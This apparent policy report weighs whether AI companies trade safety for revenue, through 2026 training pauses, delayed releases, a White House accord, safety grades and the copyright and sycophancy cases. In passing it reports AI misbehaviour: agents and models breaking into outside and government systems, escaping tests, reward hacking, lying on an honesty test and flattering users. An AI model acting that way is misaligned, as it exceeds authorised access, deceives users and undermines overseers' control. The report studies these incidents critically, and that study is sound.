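The complaint against Google is about testing, or at least about publishing the results. In its framework, Google promises to evaluate any update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for harder problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

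A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did the tests before the update, users went a week without the information but were not necessarily less protected.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI set an unusually precise limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. Of the three cases, this looks most like a broken promise, because xAI set a numerical limit, released a model that exceeded it, and announced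 an exception only when it needed one.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list cannot show how often companies keep their promises. A fair count would cover every major release and record which safeguards the company's framework required, whether they were in place at release, and how long any missing ones would have delayed it. The length of the delay would help distinguish carelessness from greed, since a company that skipped a test lasting one afternoon probably didn't do so to avoid losing revenue.

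### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

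The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
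- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The part of the agreement about breaking into systems came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta admitted that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

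The accord has no penalties. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules, so a company would not break the law by skipping an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

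None of the four layers specifies how much risk is too much. An auditor could confirm that a company measures a danger accurately, and the company could then release the model anyway. The board committee has the most power to prevent that, but its independence may be limited at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace directors.

Signing the accord is weak evidence that a company will put safety before revenue, because the signatories gave up little and may have made stricter laws less likely. Huang said at the ceremony that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". If that is right, companies would have commercial reasons to do most of what they promised without an accord. A better test will come if an outside auditor reports a serious problem shortly before a profitable launch. But the auditors report to a board committee, so the public may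 never hear about it.

### Grades and case studies

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, including its safety framework and its preparations for extreme risks, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range.

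Low grades for every company are consistent with the weak version of the claim, that companies take less care than society would want, if the experts' standards resemble those of a well-informed public. Critics of the companies have more reason than most to publish such an index, though the institute does not set the grades itself. The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may get a worse grade than it deserves. The index cannot show that a company neglected safety because of money, since a company that lacked skill or saw the danger differently would get the same grade.

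Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, tries to explain how commercial pressure weakens safety and ethics teams inside companies. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on five points: what ethics structures they have, whether these can influence decisions, how much competitive pressure they face, whether staff can get a concern heard, and what happened in the end. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its review processes but they no longer affect what it builds or releases. In "ethics washing", by contrast, a company sets up such processes mainly to look responsible.

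Frimpong concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where formal structures are well developed. Google spread responsibility across engineering, legal, policy and research teams, which made disputes harder to resolve. The evidence on OpenAI includes the reorganisation of its safety teams and the departure of prominent researchers. Meta tended to respond to problems after deployment instead of preventing them.

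The study's design made it hard for Frimpong to reach any other conclusion. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they had already had public controversies over ethics or governance, so the study was bound to find conflicts. All four also faced strong competition, so there was no company under less pressure to compare them with. Frimpong used only public documents, which rarely reveal how a company made a decision, and coded them alone, so another researcher might have read them differently.

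Two of the cases fit the theory poorly. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but still treats the company as an example of the danger because it is under the same pressure. At Google, the main evidence is the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT started the current competition. Frimpong intended the study to develop a theory, and it is useful for that. Testing the theory would require comparing decisions from before and after competition intensified, preferably with internal records of which safety objections managers accepted.

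### What companies research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies alone produced 383 of the safety papers, though the influence of published research is harder to measure than its volume.

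Safety papers made up 15% or 18% of the companies' output and 12% or 13% of the universities', depending on whether the totals for the two groups already include those papers. This is unclear because the totals add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 short of the headline figure. By this measure, the companies did not neglect safety research compared with academics, though they have more reason to study it because they sell the models.

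Companies' share of the research varied by topic. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, and divided credit for each paper according to its authors' employers. By this measure, companies wrote 30% of all the papers, but 46% of those on factual and coding errors, 15% of the medical papers, and 13% of those on misinformation, spam and phishing. Six company papers dealt with flattery, persuasion and related behaviour. Strauss and colleagues found none from either group on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

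This roughly matches the difference Trout expects between harm to customers and harm to outsiders, because errors drive away paying customers while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the pattern comes from only about 70 company papers, and medicine does not fit it well, because hospitals are customers too. A keyword search also misses papers that use different words.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives shaped what the companies studied, but they also blame a belief that the greatest danger comes from future models acting on their own. Some researchers held that belief long before it was profitable. A company that studies how to control a future model instead of how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers may therefore be following its convictions, its commercial interests or both.

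Counts of papers are also a poor measure of spending or unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues left out the safety reports that companies publish with new models, although these contain much of what outsiders know about how the companies test products. They also found signs that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If so, the company could be doing as much safety research as before but sharing less of it with rivals, who could use it to make their models safer.

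### Which risks companies admit to

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider group of companies. It uses 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. An AI model sorted passages into 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results.

The percentages measure how many companies acknowledge in a public statement that each risk exists or is relevant. Despite the title, they do not measure how many are dealing with the risk, because a company counts even if it describes no response.

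| Risk | 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |

Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each risk with the measures companies were taking against it, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one such measure, and 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk.

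The gap between 41% and 4% partly reflects what these companies do. Almost all of them use AI, and any large employer could discriminate with it, for example when screening job applicants. A food manufacturer such as Nestlé has much less reason to discuss models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Three of the four companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities were in the information sector, where they made up 17% of the 18 companies. Similarly, 40% of companies that supply AI chips, cloud services or data acknowledged environmental harm, compared with 16% of all the companies.

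The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI are a better test because they have an obvious reason to discuss both kinds of risk. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The study covered only publicly listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Including them would have raised the misalignment figure, since Anthropic's policy discusses that risk at length.

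Saeri and colleagues also compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks to which the experts thought their industry was vulnerable, but no more likely to acknowledge those the experts considered most severe or thought companies were most responsible for addressing. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems.

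Companies mostly disclose risks that could hurt their own business, which fits the economics of externalities. Discrimination harms outsiders too, but it has been illegal in many countries for decades, and a company can lose a lawsuit over it. The study cannot establish that the law is why they disclose this risk. A company may also manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing.

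Compulsory disclosure might change what companies do as well as what they publish. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar European companies, after they were required to disclose emissions in their annual reports. Emissions are easier to measure than most AI risks, so a similar rule for AI might achieve less. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and state which measures address each one, which would let outsiders check the measures as well as the reported risks.

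## Models delayed, restricted or withheld in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI several times held back models or stopped training them, citing safety. These decisions are the best evidence against the strong version of the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on what prompted each decision, what the company held back and for how long, what it lost, who could check, and what its rivals did in the meantime.

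News reports often use "pause" to mean either delaying a release or halting training. A company that delays releasing a finished model starts losing sales at once, while one that pauses training loses them only months later, and may not lose any if it catches up. A company can also pause one stage of training and continue another. The stages include pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which it then practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

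### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was open to all users, while Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards against hacking, went only to Glasswing partners.

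Most customers therefore waited about two months and then got a more restricted product. Anthropic lost two months of general sales of its most capable model. The danger was at least partly real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

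Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In response, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. The change was expensive, but better security also protects the company's trade secrets.

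On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August. Anthropic had no choice, so the suspension is not evidence of restraint. Officials may have thought Anthropic had released the models too soon or too widely.

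### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had concluded the night before the announcement that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

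Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date. Besides Astra's test results, the company cited a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

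OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure in dollars. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. With the same number of chips, OpenAI could run about a sixth less of that activity. The monitoring rule covers only training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and any use of Astra with tools. If those made up a quarter of the company's computing (an invented figure), monitoring would add about 5% to the total. Unlike a two-week pause, this use of computing power lasts as long as the monitoring does.

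Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. So OpenAI kept a promise after it became expensive, contrary to what the strong version predicts. The conditional version can explain this more easily, because OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and California law already required it to follow its framework. The small maximum fine would hardly have worried OpenAI, but the company may have feared stricter laws or more bad publicity.

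OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, after the UK AI Security Institute had tested it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In December the institute reported that its results, obtained with the model's safeguards off, supported the Critical rating. OpenAI had therefore used the delay to prepare safeguards for a very dangerous ability before selling a model with that ability.

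### A second pause and a delayed release

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. This condition is very hard for outsiders to check because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence.

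Three days later OpenAI delayed the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

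Here managers listened to objections from their own staff and put off selling a product. Customers could instead use Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, or Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in October. However, customers might have disliked an agent that did things they had not authorised, so fixing it first may have been good business. The announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when a reputation for caution was especially useful.

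The delay was fairly short. By 17 November, Epoch AI was comparing a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's latest model, so OpenAI's customers had an improved Astra within about seven weeks.

### Anthropic's training pauses

Anthropic began pausing training before the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began to show signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). In April it stopped changing its practice tasks for about a month because, it says, staff had been producing new tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them.

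In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its riskier practice tasks for several weeks. It had resumed training on most of them by 31 August. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the same period, so neither company slowed down while its main rival continued at full pace.

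The April freeze is useful evidence because no scandal prompted it. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, so Anthropic would have had to fix its practice tasks even if it cared only about sales.

On 30 November, three weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Dario Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

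Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It had already moved dozens. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay," as quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

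Some reports described the six weeks as a delayed release, perhaps because the essay also discusses release delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This delayed some launches. The company had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei called these delays "costly".

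The release delays probably cost Anthropic money sooner than the training delay will. But Amodei does not name the models or give the dates in his account of the release delays, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

If the next model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $184 million a day by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week training delay would cost the company roughly $770 million in revenue. Faster growth would increase the loss, and catching up on part of the delay would reduce it. The delay might also save some money, because computers not used for pretraining can serve customers, which would reduce the need for expensive short-term rentals.

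### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic put its federal business at risk by refusing to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, though the refusal did not delay a model.

The government punished Anthropic for this restraint, so fear of regulators cannot explain the refusal. In most of the other cases, companies could hope that caution would please officials. Anthropic may still have expected to gain customers or recruits who admired its position. The dispute did not ruin the business, since third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. But managers could not have known how fast sales would grow.

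The refusal may have helped the public less than it hurt the company. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* treats the dispute as an example of a general weakness in voluntary commitments, which is that if one company refuses on ethical grounds, another will step in. That would limit what the refusal achieved, but it wouldn't change how much Anthropic was willing to risk.

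### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | What the company held back | Likely cost | Who could check | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (release), April | Hacking ability | General access, for about two months | General sales of its best model | Selected organisations with access | Kept updating their models |
| Anthropic's freeze (training), April | Flawed practice tasks | Changes to those tasks, for about a month | Staff time and slower training | Mainly Anthropic | OpenAI had not yet paused |
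| OpenAI's first pause (training), August | Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, the largest run for longer | Delayed research and permanent monitoring | Outside groups reviewed the incident | Anthropic paused some training |
| Anthropic's pause (training), August | Incidents in security tests | Riskier practice tasks, for several weeks | Delayed training | METR agreed to review the incidents | OpenAI paused some training |
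| OpenAI's second pause (training), September | Agents exceeding instructions on government websites | Latest models, until safeguards improved | Delayed training | Mainly OpenAI | Anthropic released new models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (release), September | Researchers' concerns | The model; a newer version was out within seven weeks | Some sales | Anyone could see that it was not on sale | Anthropic released new models |
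| Anthropic's launches (release), autumn | Weak misuse classifiers | Some launches, for an unstated time | Some sales | Evaluators inside the company | OpenAI and Google kept updating their models |
| Next Claude model (training), November | A higher safety standard | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | Later sales and over 100 staff moved | Evaluators inside the company | OpenAI and Google kept updating their models |
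| Pentagon terms | Demand for any lawful use | Permission for some military uses | Federal business | The government's response was public | A rival could take the work |

Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek seem to have made no comparable announcements. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal a pause when it described the one it made in August. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal tests over the summer, so those companies had reason to pause too. Either may have done so without announcing it. If they did not, the two companies that announced pauses, which are also the two that say the most about safety, are poor evidence of how the whole industry behaves.

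### Are the pauses long enough to matter?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used. The effect is small mainly because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

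Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The company intends this to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei wants a law setting the waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
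|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians from Lifland's model are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait for every model delays dangerous capabilities more than a longer pause in a single training run.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic trained six more generations of models before losing control of them, waiting each time would delay that loss by only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

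Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. There is some support for this in an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. Amodei also says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

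Amodei and Lifland measure different things, since a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a product a month late even if the delay barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. The commercial loss is the relevant test of the strong version of the claim. Lifland's estimate matters more for the weak version, because a public that shared the critics' fears would want delays of months or years.

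### Did embarrassment force the companies to act?

OpenAI's September training pause came within hours of a damaging disclosure, and both companies' August pauses followed incidents that alarmed the public. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development. The three pauses fit the conditional version well, because the companies took more care once their carelessness had become embarrassing.

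OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it admitted that the incident had made them more urgent. Astra's test results make the denial somewhat more plausible, because OpenAI's framework required a response to them regardless of the July incident. OpenAI also says Astra was not involved in the incident.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to attribute to embarrassment because no particular incident preceded it. But the company was under pressure. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and days later, when the company's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The restriction of Mythos Preview and the April freeze came before the declaration and the protest, so embarrassment explains them less well.

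### Can anyone verify a training pause?

A pause in training is harder for customers to verify than the withholding of a model, because they cannot see a company's training schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be outrageous and that somebody would probably expose it.

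Three outside evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier training plans with the computing power it used in November and December. Anthropic had earlier given METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks, but the purpose was to investigate the July incidents, not to confirm that training had stopped.

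Anthropic has also become less open in one respect. It reportedly did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had excluded the institute from such tests. The institute could have judged whether the model was ready, although it could not have verified a training pause.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who disputed the company's reading of its safety framework, told Nolan that the August pauses were "a good first step." He wants slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Both companies say they favour a coordinated system. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI "will act unilaterally" in the meantime.

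### Caution as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's recent decisions with OpenAI's in 2019. That year, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released the model in stages over the following months. Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued publicly for holding it back.

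Gizmodo's *Anthropic's models hyped as scarily powerful apparently scared the government too much* criticises Anthropic for playing down its models' powers once the government had suspended access to them. Anthropic had a fair defence, because it had warned when it released Fable 5 that it probably could not stop every attempt to get around the safeguards. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accuses both companies of expressing only token support for global safeguards while continuing to develop their models.

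Amodei would not regard a commercial benefit from a safety decision as a sign of bad faith. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In a race to the top, safety is supposed to bring commercial benefits, but this also makes a safe decision weaker evidence of restraint. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the November delay, so at least some investors did not see the delay as a sacrifice.

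Still, publicity cannot explain all of these measures. Anthropic's April freeze on practice tasks and its limits on employees' use of an unreleased model impress few customers, and both probably slowed its research.

### Which decisions were costly restraint?

Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026) agrees only in part, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into its decision.

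Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the most convincing case because the company risked losing a large customer and the government opposed its restraint. Mythos Preview is the next most convincing because Anthropic had a finished product that many customers wanted, no law is known to have required it to wait, and the danger was real. The main doubt about the second case is how much blame Anthropic avoided by waiting.

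OpenAI's August pause was probably costly too, but the company was under strong outside pressure. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will keep an expensive promise under scrutiny than that it would do so unobserved. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI some sales but may have prevented complaints about a faulty product. Too little is known about the length of OpenAI's September training pause, or about Anthropic's delayed launches, to say whether either was a serious sacrifice.

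Anthropic's November delay looks like costly restraint so far, and it seems to go beyond what its safety policy requires. The loss will depend on when the next model goes on sale and how much of the lost time Anthropic makes up. The case for calling the delay costly restraint will be much stronger if security is still inadequate in January and Anthropic extends the delay while OpenAI releases a better model.

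A company can still benefit from a model it withholds from the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and companies use their best models to develop new ones. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). That would lose sales, but it could increase a company's lead over its rivals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Limits on internal use are therefore a better sign of restraint than a delayed launch alone.

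Together, these cases make it hard to argue that companies always choose revenue when it conflicts with another concern. They are much weaker evidence against the conditional version, because most of the holds came when governments, journalists or employees were watching closely. They don't refute the weak version either.

These cases don't show how often safety wins. Companies announce the models they hold back, but nobody has a comparable list of models they released despite objections from their own staff. OpenAI's researchers prevailed over GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the company had earlier ignored staff warnings and released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Only the companies have the records to show how often that has already happened.

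## Harm to users, lawbreaking and what it cost

Courts and regulators can sometimes force a company to hand over such records. They also determine how much an illegal or harmful decision costs the company. Under the conditional version of the claim, companies hold back because of that cost.

### When breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker published a simple theory of lawbreaking in 1968. Applied to a company that cares only about profit, it predicts that the company will obey a law if

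pF + S > G.

G is the extra profit from breaking the law, p is the chance of getting caught and having to pay, F is the penalty, and S is the value of the sales the company expects to lose through bad publicity or a suspension. This rule predicts how a company will respond to the penalty it expects, while Choi and colleagues' liability formula gives the payment that would be best for society.

Anthropic's copyright settlement shows how to apply the rule. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, according to a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that Alsup held that AI companies could train their models on books they had legally bought, but not on illegal copies. Anthropic then settled with the authors and publishers for $1.5 billion.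 The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before costs and fees, about four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

Whether $1.5 billion is a lot depends on the comparison:

| Yardstick | Amount | Size of the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $184 million a day | About 8 days |
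| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $15 million a day | About 100 days |
| Money Anthropic had raised by mid-2022 | About $0.7 billion | About twice as much |
| Usual minimum damages for the listed works | $362 million | About 4 times as much |
| Maximum damages for deliberate infringement | $72.4 billion | About 2% |

Anthropic was much smaller in August 2025, when the two sides signed the main terms, than in the year critics use to say it paid for its piracy with eight days' sales, so their figure understates the cost. Even 2025 sales are too late for the deterrence rule, which depends on what managers expected when they copied the books, before Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023.

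G is not everything that Claude later earned, either, because Anthropic could have bought many of the same books. It is the cost of buying and scanning them, plus whatever the company gained by having them sooner. Suppose that came to $150 million. Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments between October 2025 and September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki. If money cost the company 15% a year, those payments were worth only about $820 million in mid-2022. Ignoring lost sales, copying would then have paid if managers thought the chance of such a penalty was below 18%. (The $150 million and the 15% are invented.)

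They may well have thought so, since no author had yet sued an AI developer for training on books. The company also could not have paid $1.5 billion in 2022, so bankruptcy would have capped its loss.

Alsup's ruling gives some evidence of what managers were thinking. Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting the books lawfully, but Anthropic later became less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. Fear of liability therefore changed what Anthropic did before the authors sued that August, as the conditional version predicts, although the company kept the pirated files.

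The settlement does little for many authors whose books Anthropic copied. It covers only books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, and the court overruled objections from authors who had not registered. Authors in the settlement gave up claims over past copying, but they did not license future use, and they can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. Several people have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

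### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

Anthropic's managers knew that copyright law existed, but no law clearly forbade OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

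Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and behaviour and tried it on a small number of users. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and a week later admitted that launching it was "the wrong call."

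Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a commercial motive for the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, four of whom said that trial users were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH, than to the alternatives. The share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

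The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, and the internal messages would settle the question.

On either account, OpenAI gave a measure of popularity more weight than the judgement of its own reviewers. That does not prove that managers knowingly accepted harm in return for revenue. The reviewers had no figures to show how bad the problem was, and people may like a chatbot more because it is more useful. But OpenAI could have had those figures. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed flattery among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid. OpenAI had also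 studied 981 people with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more.)

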